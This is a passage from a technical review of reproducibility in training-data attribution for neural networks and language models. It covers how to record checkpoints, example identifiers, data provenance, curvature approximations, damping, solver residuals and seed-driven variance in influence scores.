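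A wrong checkpoint can also go unnoticed because its attribution scores validate well. In a test with GPT-2 and a set of Wikipedia articles, *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) compares TRAK scores computed before and after fine-tuning. The scores from the original model had a slightly higher LDS for predicting the fine-tuned model's behaviour, so a team that loaded the original model by mistake would not detect the error from its LDS.

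The record should give the checkpoint's step number, the rule used to select it, and a hash of the checkpoint file. "Best checkpoint" is too vague, since it could mean the one with the lowest validation loss or the one with the highest accuracy. Vitel and Chhabra chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and found that it worked better than the one with the highest accuracy or the one from the last epoch.

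### What "example 1,042" refers to

Suppose a team publishes a file of scores in which example 1,042 has the most influence on a model's answer about lava. In the original dataset, document 1,041 is a bread recipe, 1,042 is an article on volcanoes and 1,043 is a football report. A second team downloads the same documents and looks up example 1,042, but small differences in how it prepared the data change which text has that number.

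| How the second team numbers its examples | Text of example 1,042 |
|---|---|
| One document per example, counting from 1 | Article on volcanoes |
| As in the first row, but splits one long earlier document in two | Bread recipe |
| As in the first row, but removes one earlier duplicate | Football report |
| As in the first row, but counts from 0 | Football report |

The score belongs to a different text, so the second team might wrongly conclude that the attribution method had failed, or invent a reason why a bread recipe should affect an answer about lava.

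Language-model developers often join all documents into one long stream and cut it at fixed intervals. Suppose two teams both cut every 512 tokens, but only the first puts a separator token between documents. If 1,500 documents end before the second team's example 1,042, the text of that example appears 1,500 tokens later in the first team's stream. That is almost three examples later, so most of the text is in the first team's example 1,045.

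In Pythia, each training sequence has 2,048 tokens and can contain several documents. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) points out that the model can attend across the boundaries between them. The loss on one document can therefore depend on an unrelated document before it. Nishida and colleagues treat each whole sequence as one example, which matches the model's training input. Authors who score single documents instead should say whether they kept the neighbouring text when computing gradients.

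A document can also appear more than once with different neighbours. The standard Pythia models saw their dataset, the Pile, once. The versions trained on deduplicated data went through it about one and a half times, according to *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024). *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) explains that the second pass used the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences. Removing a repeated document would therefore mean changing more than one sequence.

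Duplicates make it harder still to define the effect of one example. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses a benchmark that changes one property of the training text at a time, and reports that redundancy lowers attribution performance. *SCARV* (2026) treats duplicates and near-duplicates as one reason rankings are unstable across random seeds. Near-duplicates can also affect what the model retains. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned on questions and answers. The model's output for a record with near-duplicates had a BLEU score (word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1) of 0.499, compared with 0.086 for a record that appeared once.

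Authors should report how they found duplicate training examples, whether they removed them and, if not, which examples duplicate each other. Readers can then tell whether removing an example leaves a copy in the training data.

Data order matters for any method that follows the training path. Lee, Smith and colleagues wanted more frequent checkpoints than the public ones, so they trained their own Pythia-14M on the same dataset in a different order and on different hardware. They state that this is not the original run. Nishida and colleagues had to leave out one retrained version of Pythia because the released files lacked its data indices. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* excludes the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints may not match the published data order.

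These cases suggest that an example's identifier should combine the dataset revision, the source document's own identifier, the range of tokens or characters, and a hash of the text. This is less convenient than a position in a list but more durable. An invented identifier for the article on volcanoes is "web-text revision 7c1e, document volcano-88, characters 0–2,310, SHA-256 starting 3fa9". Readers can use the hash to detect changes to the text and find exact duplicates, and the other fields to tell those duplicates apart.

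If the training run has a fixed order, the training step and the row within the batch complete each example's identifier. The author should also publish the filtering and splitting code, along with the number of examples before and after each stage, because a difference in these counts is often the first sign that two teams prepared the data differently.

### Synthetic training data

When a model generates the training examples, a researcher may want to attribute a behaviour to an earlier source, such as the prompt or scenario that produced an example. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) examines this problem in a dataset of synthetic Japanese speech about handing over care from one worker to another. Both authors work at Blossom AI, which appears to own the data, so this is a company's check of its own records. The paper also discusses offering paid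 access to the data.

They describe the path from a source to a behaviour as a chain:

$$z\longrightarrow x\longrightarrow m\longrightarrow r\longrightarrow b$$

To attribute an observed behaviour to a source specification, a researcher needs a record of which training items were generated from the specification, which dataset version lists those items in its manifest, and which training run used that version to produce the model that showed the behaviour.

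Chang and Zhu describe two possible histories of a training item x. In history A, source z generates x. In history B, another source, z′, generates an identical x, and someone later attaches z to it as a label. The manifest, training run and behaviour are the same in both. A search for the effects of z should include x in history A but not in history B. However, if the database stores z only as a label, without recording whether z generated the item, the two histories have identical records. An influence method could give x a good score and still not show which source deserves the credit.

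The first manifest contained 221 clips made from 32 hand-written scenarios. Two training runs used the same 182 clips, and the stored outputs covered exactly the 39 clips held back for testing. Chang and Zhu could therefore trace the later steps in the company's records, from the manifest to the runs and from the runs to the outputs.

The records of the earlier steps were incomplete. They identified the generating models by floating aliases, which can later point to newer models, instead of by dated versions. They didn't show which speech software or code made each clip, and one prompt used for checking had no version number. A merged file also made it unclear which scenario some clips came from. The audio files are intact, but nobody can now establish exactly how those clips were made.

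For future datasets, Chang and Zhu recommend recording the source, the selection policy, the sampling temperature, the versions of the generator, prompt, code and speech software, and each item's status before and after filtering. Their paper contains no influence scores, and they do not claim that any clip caused a behaviour.

The first manifest has about seven clips per scenario, so deleting one clip usually leaves several others with the same underlying content. To estimate the effect of a scenario in a counterfactual, a researcher has to remove all of its clips together. The company assigned whole scenarios, not single clips, to the training and test sets for a similar reason.

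### Binding files to claims

A list of hashes connects a published number to the files behind it. Li and Li keep such a list for their training study, with SHA-256 hashes of analysis reports, result tables, data archives and protocol documents, and they store the analysis scripts next to their outputs. They also disclose gaps so that readers can tell which results have weaker support. The full tables for 40 steps of one run were still on the training server and had no hash in the list, and the project folder lacked two audit files that their reports cite.

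If the owner of a ledger can edit it, they can change a result file and replace its hash to match. Publishing the ledger, or at least a single hash of the whole ledger, on the day of the experiment lets readers detect later changes.

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose signed attestations, which are statements about how a file was produced, tied to the file's hash and signed with a cryptographic key. For a training run, the attestation would cover the data versions and sampling policy, the code and configuration, the software environment, the hardware, the hyperparameters and seeds, and the logs and output files. Before a model enters a trusted system, an automatic check would verify the signature and hold back models with insufficient evidence. This is a position paper, so it has no results yet on how well the approach works.

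For attribution, a signature would show who made a claim about a checkpoint and that the claim refers to those exact weights. It would not show that the claim is true, because a developer can sign a wrong list of training data by mistake or on purpose. Only other evidence, such as a repeated training run, could expose the error.

Tan and colleagues also suggest storing some entries, including the random seeds, as hashes. A hash lets a reader confirm a seed obtained elsewhere, but a second team needs the seed itself to repeat the run. Records meant for reproduction should therefore include the actual values where possible.

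### When the weights or data are private

A company that cannot release its model can still publish the hash of the checkpoint, the step number, the scored layers and the precision. For private data, it can publish the number of examples, the preparation rules and an identifier for each example. If the identifiers are ordinary hashes, an outsider may be able to recover short or predictable texts by hashing likely sentences and looking for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, and the company can later give the key to an auditor.

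Chang and Zhu offer an example of partial disclosure. On request, they provide total counts, a script that checks the arithmetic, a notebook of the audit, a table linking the numbers in the paper to their sources, and a template of the record format filled with invented data. With these, an outsider can check that the published counts agree with one another but can't repeat the extraction from the private database. The company may also give qualified researchers access to the audio and transcripts under a data-use agreement.

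Even with this information, only someone with access to the private files can recompute an influence score. The published hashes let that person confirm that the files are the ones behind the original result. Outsiders can run the same code on a public model and dataset, which tests the code and perhaps the general finding. The TRAK result with GPT-2 suggests that an open base model may sometimes substitute for its private fine-tuned version, but it comes from one small model and one dataset. An author who reports scores from a substitute should name both models and say which one produced the gradients.

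## Recording the curvature approximation, damping and solver error

Two teams can use the same checkpoint, training examples and target sample and rank the examples in opposite orders because they invert the curvature matrix differently. "We used influence functions with damping 0.001" does not specify which matrix the team damped, what data they estimated it from or how close their solver came to the exact solution. Zhu and Cangelosi explain both LiSSA and EK-FAC in their review, then report an LDS of 0.50 on handwritten digits, 0.47 on pictures of clothing, 0.46 on flowers and 0.43 on food. They do not say which method produced these results, what damping they used or how many iterations they ran, so a team that got 0.35 on the same images would not know which setting to check first.

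### The curvature matrix

The Hessian of the training loss is the sum of two parts:

$$H=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i J_i^\top H_i^{(y)}J_i}_{G}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i\sum_k\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial y_k}\,\nabla_\theta^2\,y_{ik}}_{R}$$

Here y_ik is the network's k-th output on example i, J_i holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and H_i^(y) is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss-Newton matrix G leaves out R, the term containing the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. R is small when the model fits every example so well that the loss hardly changes with the outputs. The choice between H and G therefore matters most for models whose training was stopped early.

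A team that uses the Hessian also has to check that its damping exceeds the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue. Otherwise the damped matrix still has negative curvature, and the function that conjugate gradient is meant to minimise has no minimum.

For cross-entropy and squared error, the Fisher matrix equals G when its labels are sampled from the model's predictions. The empirical Fisher matrix uses the dataset's labels instead, and some papers call both matrices "Fisher". In the ASTRA paper, Andrew Wang and colleagues sample labels from the model and warn that the empirical version has different properties. Weiyi Wang and colleagues use the empirical version in the hyperparameter study.

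Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability p of 0.99 on every training example. The Fisher curvature with respect to the logit is p(1 − p) = 0.0099, and the empirical Fisher curvature is (1 − p)² = 0.0001. With damping λ = 0.001, the inverses are about 92 and 909, which differ by a factor of ten even though λ is the same. The two matrices would agree on average if the model misclassified 1% of these examples, as its probabilities imply, but a network that has memorised its training data misclassifies almost none of them.

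### Blocks and fitting data

For some networks, the choice between H and G does not matter if layers are treated as independent. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Hessians Matter* that R has no within-layer part when the activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is. The layer blocks of H and G are then identical, even though the full matrices differ.

EK-FAC's result also depends on the data used to estimate the statistics of each layer's inputs and output gradients. If a team fits these statistics on 500 tokens for a layer with 1,024 inputs, the estimated input covariance has at most 500 non-zero eigenvalues, so at least 524 input directions appear to have no curvature. Damping of 0.001 then multiplies a gradient by 1,000 in those directions. A training example outside the fitting sample may have a large gradient component there and receive a huge score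 only because the sample was small.

The record should give the number of examples and tokens used to estimate the curvature, how the team selected them, and how many labels it sampled for each input. According to Andrew Wang and colleagues, teams usually sample one label per input, which adds some error. For convolutional layers, the curvature approximation also assumes that derivatives at different image positions are uncorrelated and that the statistics are the same at every position.

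Some experiments need two curvature matrices. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, trace the behaviour of a fine-tuned model back to its pre-training data. They assume that fine-tuning kept the parameters close to the pre-trained ones, with a penalty of strength α, and obtain

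$$\nabla f(\theta^{\rm ft})^\top\left(G_{\rm ft}+(\lambda_{\rm ft}+\alpha)I\right)^{-1}\left(G_{\rm pt}+\lambda_{\rm pt}I\right)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^{\rm pt})$$

where "pt" marks the pre-trained model and "ft" the fine-tuned one. Each matrix has its own checkpoint, fitting data and damping. Only the sum of λ_ft and α affects the score, so a paper that reports one without the other has not fixed the result.

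### The cost of each approximation

Hong and colleagues measured how each simplification affects the LDS. They used small networks and 8 × 8 images of digits so they could compute the exact Hessian. For each setting, they retrained 5,000 models, using 50 seeds on each of 100 random halves of the 1,617 training images. They then moved step by step from the Hessian to K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the corrected eigenvalues.

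The table shows their results for networks with eight layers of 16 units. In each cell, the first number is the step's share of the total increase in matrix error between the Hessian and K-FAC. The second is its share of the total loss in LDS.

| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% / 71.6% | 2.6% / 19.4% | 0.04% / 5.2% |
| Gauss-Newton to layer blocks | 6.7% / 13.1% | 12.6% / 26.3% | 8.3% / 47.0% |
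| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6% / −2.3% | 26.8% / 30.4% | 50.7% / 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% / 17.6% | 58.1% / 24.0% | 41.0% / 39.2% |

More accurate matrices generally gave a higher LDS, but the step that added the most matrix error was often not the one that lowered LDS the most. After 10 epochs, dropping R added only 3.5% of the error but caused 72% of the loss in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, dropping the interactions between layers caused the largest share of the loss, 47%, but the total loss had shrunk during training and was fairly small by then.

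Hong and colleagues' numbers may not carry over to normal practice, because they used no damping and tested only tiny networks, none of them convolutional networks or transformers. They discarded every eigenvalue smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value and did not test other cut-offs. This rule ignores flat directions that damping would weight heavily. For example, a direction with a curvature of 0.00005 gets a weight of zero under their rule, but 952 with damping of 0.001. A team that truncates eigenvalues therefore has to report the threshold as carefully as it would report the damping strength λ.

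### Damping and projection dimension

In a direction with curvature σ, the damped inverse multiplies the gradient by 1/(σ + λ). Damping barely changes the weight of directions with curvature far above λ. Directions with curvature far below λ all get a weight of about 1/λ, so the choice of λ determines how much these flat directions count.

Weiyi Wang and colleagues tested how much an attribution method's settings affect its results on digits, photographs and Wikipedia text. They varied one or two settings at a time and kept the others at their defaults. In one test with conjugate gradient, raising the damping term λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

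More damping may have caused the increase by giving the flat directions a better weight or by making the system easier to solve. By default, the study ran ten conjugate-gradient steps with no convergence test. For curvatures between 0 and 1, the standard worst-case bound for this solver guarantees that at most 27% of the initial error remains after ten steps if λ is 0.01, but the bound is too loose to be useful if λ is 0.0001. Reporting the solver error at each λ would have helped separate the two explanations.

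A report also needs to state the units of λ, in addition to whether the loss is summed or averaged. If a program sets the damping to 0.1 times the average eigenvalue of each layer, two layers with averages of 0.02 and 0.0005 get damping of 0.002 and 0.00005. A reader who takes "0.1" as the value of λ would overdamp both.

In the hyperparameter study, both TRAK and LoGra, another method that projects gradients, became more sensitive to λ as the projection dimension grew. Weiyi Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger projected matrix is closer to singular, with more directions that have almost no curvature. TRAK's default damping in their tests was zero.

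The scaling of the projection can also change the effect of λ. If the projection matrix has random entries of +1 and −1 with no further scaling, the projected curvatures grow in proportion to the dimension, so moving from 512 to 8,192 dimensions makes the same λ 16 times weaker relative to the curvature. The record should include the dimension, the distribution of the entries and the scaling factor.

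### Solver settings

Let v be the gradient of the measurement function and x the inverse-Hessian-vector product we want. LiSSA is a Neumann-series solver. Rescaled so that it converges to x itself, its update is

$$x_{j+1}=x_j-a\left[(\tilde G+\lambda I)x_j-v\right]$$

where a is the step size and G̃ is the curvature on one mini-batch. The series converges if a is below 1/(σ_max + λ), where σ_max is the largest curvature. A single mini-batch can have a larger curvature than the whole dataset, so a step size that is safe on average may still produce enormous scores in some runs.

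Some programs store x/a instead of x, as in the earlier form. Forgetting to multiply by a at the end makes every score too large by a factor of 1/a but leaves the LDS unchanged. Others report the inverse of the step size. For example, the hyperparameter study's "scaling" of 5 is a step size of 0.2.

The starting point matters if the solver stops too soon. Public implementations often start from v, as Andrew Wang and colleagues note, and the scores at that point are plain dot products of gradients. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC solution. If the solver barely moves from either starting point, it will return plausible scores that belong to a different method.

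Papers also need to give the batch size, the number of steps and repeats, any momentum or step-size schedule, and the stopping rule. Koh and Liang chose enough steps for the estimate to "stabilize", a criterion that is hard for another team to apply. With one repeat instead of ten, they could still identify the most influential examples, although the results were noisier. This supports using fewer repeats to list the top examples for a simple digit classifier, but it gives less support to claims about exact scores.

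Step counts are not comparable between solvers. Without rounding error, conjugate gradient solves any system with only two distinct curvatures in two steps, while a Neumann series may take thousands.

### The relative residual

A solver's accuracy can be checked without knowing the right answer. Put its output x back into the equation that it was supposed to solve and measure what remains:

$$r=\frac{\lVert (G+\lambda I)x-v\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

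The relative residual, ‖Ax − v‖ / ‖v‖, measures how closely the solver's output x satisfies Ax = v, where A is the damped curvature matrix and v is the target sample's gradient. It is 0 for an exact solution and 1 if x is zero. Computing it takes one product of the curvature matrix with x, which automatic differentiation can provide without forming the matrix. Studies should compute it on the whole training set or a large fixed sample, because the last mini-batch gives a noisy value. Since each target sample has its own residual, a study with many targets should report at least the median and the largest.

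### Why stopping early adds damping

The ASTRA paper shows that a Neumann series stopped after J steps behaves like an exact solution with more damping. Assume that the solver starts from zero and uses the curvature of the full dataset. Its output is then a geometric series:

$$x_J=a\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}\left(I-a(G+\lambda I)\right)^j v=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\left[I-\left(I-a(G+\lambda I)\right)^J\right]v$$

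In a direction with curvature σ, the solver has multiplied v by

$$\frac{1-\left(1-a(\sigma+\lambda)\right)^J}{\sigma+\lambda}\;\approx\;\frac{1-e^{-aJ(\sigma+\lambda)}}{\sigma+\lambda}$$

When aJ(σ + λ) is large, the exponential vanishes and the factor is 1/(σ + λ), as it should be. When it is small, the factor is about aJ, whatever the curvature. A simpler expression has the same two limits:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma+\lambda+\frac{1}{aJ}}$$

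Stopping the solver after J steps of size a acts roughly like adding 1/(aJ) to the damping. The effect is greatest in flat directions, where σ + λ is small compared with 1/(aJ). This approximation underestimates the solver's output by at most about 23%, between the limits where σ + λ is much smaller or much larger than 1/(aJ).

This extra damping can be much larger than the damping a paper reports. The default LiSSA settings in the hyperparameter study were λ = 0.001, a step size of 0.2 and 1,000 steps. The formula gives extra damping of 1/(0.2 × 1,000) = 0.005, so the total is about 0.006, six times the stated value. A second team that used the same λ with a solver that converged would apply damping of only 0.001 and so compute a different quantity.

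### A small residual and a wrong ranking

Consider a model with two parameters, curvatures of 1 and 0.001, and damping of 0.001. The target gradient is (1, 0.1). Training example A has the gradient (1, 0) and B has (0, 0.1). The exact solution is

$$x=\left(\frac{1}{1.001},\ \frac{0.1}{0.002}\right)\approx(1.0,\ 50)$$

so A scores about 1.0 and B scores 5.0. The table shows what a solver finds if it starts from zero and takes steps of size 0.5.

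| Steps | Score of A | Score of B | Relative residual | λ + 1/(aJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 9.0% | 0.021 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 8.1% | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.16 | 3.7% | 0.003 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 4.97 | 0.07% | 0.0014 |
| Exact | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 0.001 |

After 100 steps the relative residual is only 9%, but B has less than a tenth of its true score and the ranking is wrong. The ranking becomes correct at step 223, when the residual is still 8%. The remaining error lies in the flat direction, where multiplying by the curvature shrinks an error of 45 in x to a residual of 0.09.

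Stopping the solver when its output stabilizes could also fail here. From step 99 to step 100, x changes by less than 1%, so a 1% tolerance would already have stopped the solver. Doubling the number of steps is a better check, because B's score nearly doubles between steps 100 and 200, which shows that the solver had not converged by step 100. A team could run this check on a few target samples and report how much the scores and rankings changed.

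The residual does give a guarantee once we account for the damping. The error in x is the inverse of G + λI applied to the leftover vector. Since G has no negative eigenvalues, that inverse can stretch a vector by at most 1/λ. The error in the score of a training example z_m therefore satisfies

$$|\text{score error}|\;\le\;\frac{r\,\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z_m)\rVert}{\lambda}$$

After 100 steps, this bound allows an error of 9 in B's score, which is too large to be useful when the score should be 5. After 5,000 steps, it allows errors of 0.67 for A and 0.07 for B. The computed scores are almost 4 apart, so B must rank above A.

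The bound is a worst case, and the same residual can be harmless. If the 9% error had been in the steep direction, A would have scored about 0.91 and B exactly 5.0. So no single cut-off, such as 1% or 5%, is safe for every experiment. How small the residual must be depends on the size of the gradients, the gaps between the scores and λ.

A tiny residual doesn't show that the curvature matrix and the damping λ were chosen well. The residual can be zero even if the matrix is unsuitable or λ leads to poor predictions of retraining. Raising λ usually lowers the residual, but it also changes the counterfactual.

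### Residuals for direct approximations

EK-FAC inverts its own approximate matrix directly, so its residual against that matrix is zero apart from rounding. A useful check is to compute the residual of the EK-FAC solution with the true Gauss-Newton matrix instead.

In the two-parameter example, suppose EK-FAC estimates the small curvature as 0.004 instead of 0.001. B's score is then 2.0 instead of 5.0. The residual is zero against the EK-FAC matrix and 6% against G. Authors who give a residual for EK-FAC therefore need to name the matrix they measured it against.

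Hong and colleagues use a measure of this kind. They apply the exact Hessian to each approximate solution, divide the squared length of the error by the squared length of the original gradient, and average over the training gradients. The measure is squared, so a value of 0.01 corresponds to a typical relative residual of 10%. It also has no damping term, so it is not directly comparable with a residual for G + λI.

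Zhu and Cangelosi derive an error bound for EK-FAC that depends only on its eigenvalues, and conclude that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. Their derivation assumes that EK-FAC has the right eigenvectors, the directions along which it measures curvature. Hong and colleagues found that these directions matched the true ones less well in deeper networks. Correcting the eigenvalues cannot fix this mismatch, and EK-FAC cannot be run for longer to reduce it.

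### EK-FAC as a starting point for a better solution

ASTRA removes most of this error by using EK-FAC to guide the iterations. It multiplies each Neumann step by the damped inverse of the EK-FAC matrix P:

$$x_{j+1}=x_j-a\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\left[(\tilde G+\lambda I)x_j-v\right]$$

If P equaled G and the two damping values were the same, the error would shrink by the same factor in steep and flat directions. In the two-parameter example, ten steps of size 0.5 would leave 0.1% of the error, whereas the plain series needs thousands of steps. One step of size 1 from zero gives exactly the EK-FAC solution. A record of an ASTRA run needs to include both damping values, λ and λ̃, because λ changes the final answer, while λ̃ affects only how the solver reaches it.

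Andrew Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC using the same damping and layers, so the solver was the main difference. They ran ASTRA for 200 iterations, or 300 for the language model GPT-2. ASTRA raised the LDS in almost every setting. The largest gain was with ResNet-9, a convolutional network for photographs, where the LDS rose from 0.25 to 0.6 with scores averaged over several trained models. This is consistent with the extra assumptions EK-FAC makes for convolutional layers. On pictures of clothing, the benefit was much clearer after averaging over models, which suggests that variation between training runs had made it harder to see.

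They also compared ASTRA with the plain Neumann series on one arbitrary target sample in each of four settings, with ten seeds. They tried six step sizes for each solver, from 1 down to 0.00001. The best step size for the plain series was 1, 0.1 or 0.01 depending on the dataset, and its LDS was very sensitive to the choice. ASTRA's best step size was 0.01 in all four settings, and it usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. One target per setting is weak evidence for a general rule about step sizes, but the results show that a step size copied from another dataset can fail.

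Another of their experiments supports the lesson of the two-parameter example. They set λ to 0.0001 and computed scores using only directions with curvature above a threshold, which they lowered by factors of ten from 0.1 to 0.00001. Leaving out the flatter directions lowered the LDS. With the plain series, the steep directions settled early, but the LDS kept rising as the solver made progress in the flat ones.

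In the hyperparameter study, more damping tripled the LDS, even though it reduces the weight of flat directions. That result and this one can both hold if flat directions carry useful information but also amplify errors when λ is very small. The best λ would then be neither very small nor very large, and Weiyi Wang and colleagues often found a single peak when they plotted the LDS against λ.

### Choosing the damping without retraining

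Finding that peak directly requires many retrained models. Weiyi Wang and colleagues propose a cheaper rule. They replace the LDS with a smoother version, based on ordinary Pearson correlation over all possible subsets, and ask whether it is still rising as λ increases. They prove that it is rising if a certain quantity, which depends on retrained models, exceeds

$$\xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\,t_3}},\qquad t_k=\nabla f^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}F\,\nabla f$$

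where F is the empirical Fisher matrix. Computing ξ requires only the trained model. It lies between 0 and 1, and in their experiments it rose with λ. Since the other quantity is unknown, they replace it with 0.5. A user tries a list of λ values, averages ξ over a set of target samples and picks the λ whose average is closest to 0.5.

In the two-parameter example, the rule gives ξ = 0.10 for λ = 0.001, 0.37 for 0.01 and 0.99 for 0.1, so it selects 0.01. With that damping, the exact scores are 0.99 for A and 0.91 for B, so A now ranks first. Solver error plays no part in this ranking. The example shows that the choice of λ can directly determine the order, but it includes no retraining, so it cannot show which ranking is better.

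They tested the rule in six settings, using logistic regression, simple networks, ResNet-9 and a transformer that generates music. The λ that the rule selected was much better than no damping and often close to the best value. When they instead set λ to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues, no single percentile worked well in all six settings.

The theorem behind the rule gives a sufficient condition, so failing to meet it does not prove that the LDS has peaked. The value 0.5 comes from experiments, and 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. The analysis concerns the empirical Fisher matrix, and the tests covered only that method and TRAK, so the rule's performance with EK-FAC on a large language model is unknown. The rule is also meant to produce a high LDS, which may not suit someone who wants to estimate the proximal Bregman response or find mislabelled data.

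### The search range and the selection rule

A chosen λ is hard to interpret without the rejected values. In the example above, suppose the team had tried only 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005. The same rule would have selected 0.005, and B would have ranked first with a score of 1.67. A paper that reported "λ = 0.005, chosen by the ξ rule" would be accurate, but readers could not tell that the selected value was the largest one tried. They need the full list of values, the result for each one, and the target samples used to choose λ.

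The same applies to step sizes, numbers of iterations and projection dimensions. Weiyi Wang and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks mostly took their settings from the papers that introduced each method. If researchers tune a new method on the test dataset but leave competing methods at their defaults, some of its advantage may come from the tuning. Reporting the number of settings tried for each method lets readers see this difference in tuning. If the settings were chosen using the LDS, the final result should come from other retrained models, since picking the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate performance.

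One paper can use several selection rules. To compare convergence speed, Andrew Wang and colleagues chose step sizes by how well the solver had minimised its own objective over the last ten iterations. In the experiment with flat directions, they chose the plain solver's step sizes by the LDS. They state both rules, so readers can see that the second favoured the plain solver by using information that would normally be unavailable.

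They also derived λ from the training run instead of searching for it. SOURCE treats each segment of training as a truncated series, which gives a damping of 1/(ηK) for a segment with K steps and an average learning rate of η. On the digits, the run has three segments of 640 steps each, and the learning rate is 0.03. Momentum of 0.9 makes the effective learning rate about ten times larger, so the formula gives 1/(0.3 × 640) = 0.0052, which matches the paper. For the two regression datasets, the same calculation gives about 0.018 and 0.0091, roughly ten times the printed values of 0.0017 and 0.00091. There may be a good reason, such as a different scaling of the loss, but a second team would have to ask which number to use. They can notice the discrepancy only because the paper reports both the formula and the values.

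## Recording seeds and measuring how much scores vary

Even when a team has reported every setting covered so far, its next training run can produce different scores. Suppose the team trains the same model three times, changing only the training seed, and scores two training examples against one target sample. Each score is the predicted rise in the target's loss if that example were removed from the training set.

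| Example | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | −2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Training examples A and B have the same mean score across seeds, but A's scores vary much more. A looks far more helpful than B with seed 1 and harmful with seed 3, while B is mildly helpful in every run. Readers can't see this difference if a paper reports only the means, without a measure of spread such as the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean).

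### Four sources of randomness

No standard prescribes the entries in this table. They follow from how each kind of randomness arises.

| Source | What to log | Is a seed enough to repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Seeds for initial parameters, data order and dropout; the actual data order; any interruptions | Only with the same code, libraries and hardware, so a saved checkpoint is safer |
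| Estimator | Seed and number of draws for mini-batches, sampled labels and random projections | Usually, if the code and libraries are also the same |
| Generated text | The text itself, the model, the temperature and the seed | Often not, but saved text makes the seed unnecessary |
| Hardware and arithmetic | Device type and number, library versions, precision, deterministic settings | No |

Reusing a training seed reproduces a run only if the program draws its random numbers in the same order. Interruptions can change that order without anyone noticing. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026), a study of attribution in reinforcement learning, describes a run that silently resumed from an earlier, interrupted attempt. It mixed checkpoints and ground-truth files from the two attempts but still passed a basic test of whether the model had trained. Nautiyal found the problem by checking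 for leftover checkpoints and counting the generated responses.

Removing training examples can also change the data order. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that, with a fixed batch size, even a tiny change in dataset size shifts the step at which other examples appear. One way to keep the order is to leave each excluded example in its batch and mask its gradient, as Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) do in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*.

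Estimator randomness remains even when everyone uses the same checkpoint. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives TRAK's random projections and the sampled labels in EK-FAC as examples, and describes the common remedy of averaging E independent runs. The variance of the estimator noise then falls in proportion to 1/E. But averaging over estimator seeds on one checkpoint does not reduce training noise. If estimator noise adds a standard deviation of 0.5 to example A's training standard deviation of 3.0, the total is 3.04. Averaging 25 estimator runs for each model lowers the total only to about 3.00.

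It is therefore useful to vary the two kinds of seed separately and to say which methods have no random steps. *DataDignity* (2026) does this for two attribution methods. It lists the training seeds of the learned method (42, 123 and 2024), gives a standard deviation for each result, and explains that the other method is deterministic once its inputs and settings are fixed.

The statistical analysis may need a seed too. When Nautiyal recomputed one confidence interval from 600 random resamples, its lower end moved from 0.573 to 0.561. The later version of the code uses 5,000 resamples.

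Generated text affects reproducibility when a model writes the target sample or produces its own training data, as in reinforcement learning. Nautiyal's training logs stored hashes of the responses instead of their text, so Nautiyal could not score the original responses individually and had to generate new ones from a saved checkpoint.

Hardware can change a result because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and thousands of training steps can amplify the difference. Deterministic settings can prevent this, and Lee and colleagues repeated their arithmetic model's training bit for bit. A team can check whether the settings work by training twice with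 the same seed and comparing the checkpoints.

### What one fixed seed establishes

Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, but the result can still depend on chance details of that run. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits under two data orders that differed only in the positions of the first two images of one class. Existing attribution methods gave one of these images a high score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second. Anyone who reran the first order with its seed would get the high score again, and might take that as confirmation.

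Some questions concern only a single run. An investigator may want to know why one deployed model made a particular mistake, and then it doesn't matter how other models would have turned out. Ilyas and Engstrom defend treating this as a separate attribution problem. They add that a near-perfect method for single models also solves the general problem, because a researcher can average its predictions over seeds.

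Mlodozeniec and colleagues doubt that influence functions are suited to predicting how removing training examples would change a single model. The formula is only a local estimate, and training is chaotic enough that removing a few examples can move the model to a distant part of parameter space, even with every random choice fixed. They think influence functions predict the effect across many runs better than in one.

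Many teams have enough compute for only one seed. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions on small language models, uses a single seed for training and attribution because of the compute required. It lists this among its limitations, so readers know that the results have not been tested on a second training run.

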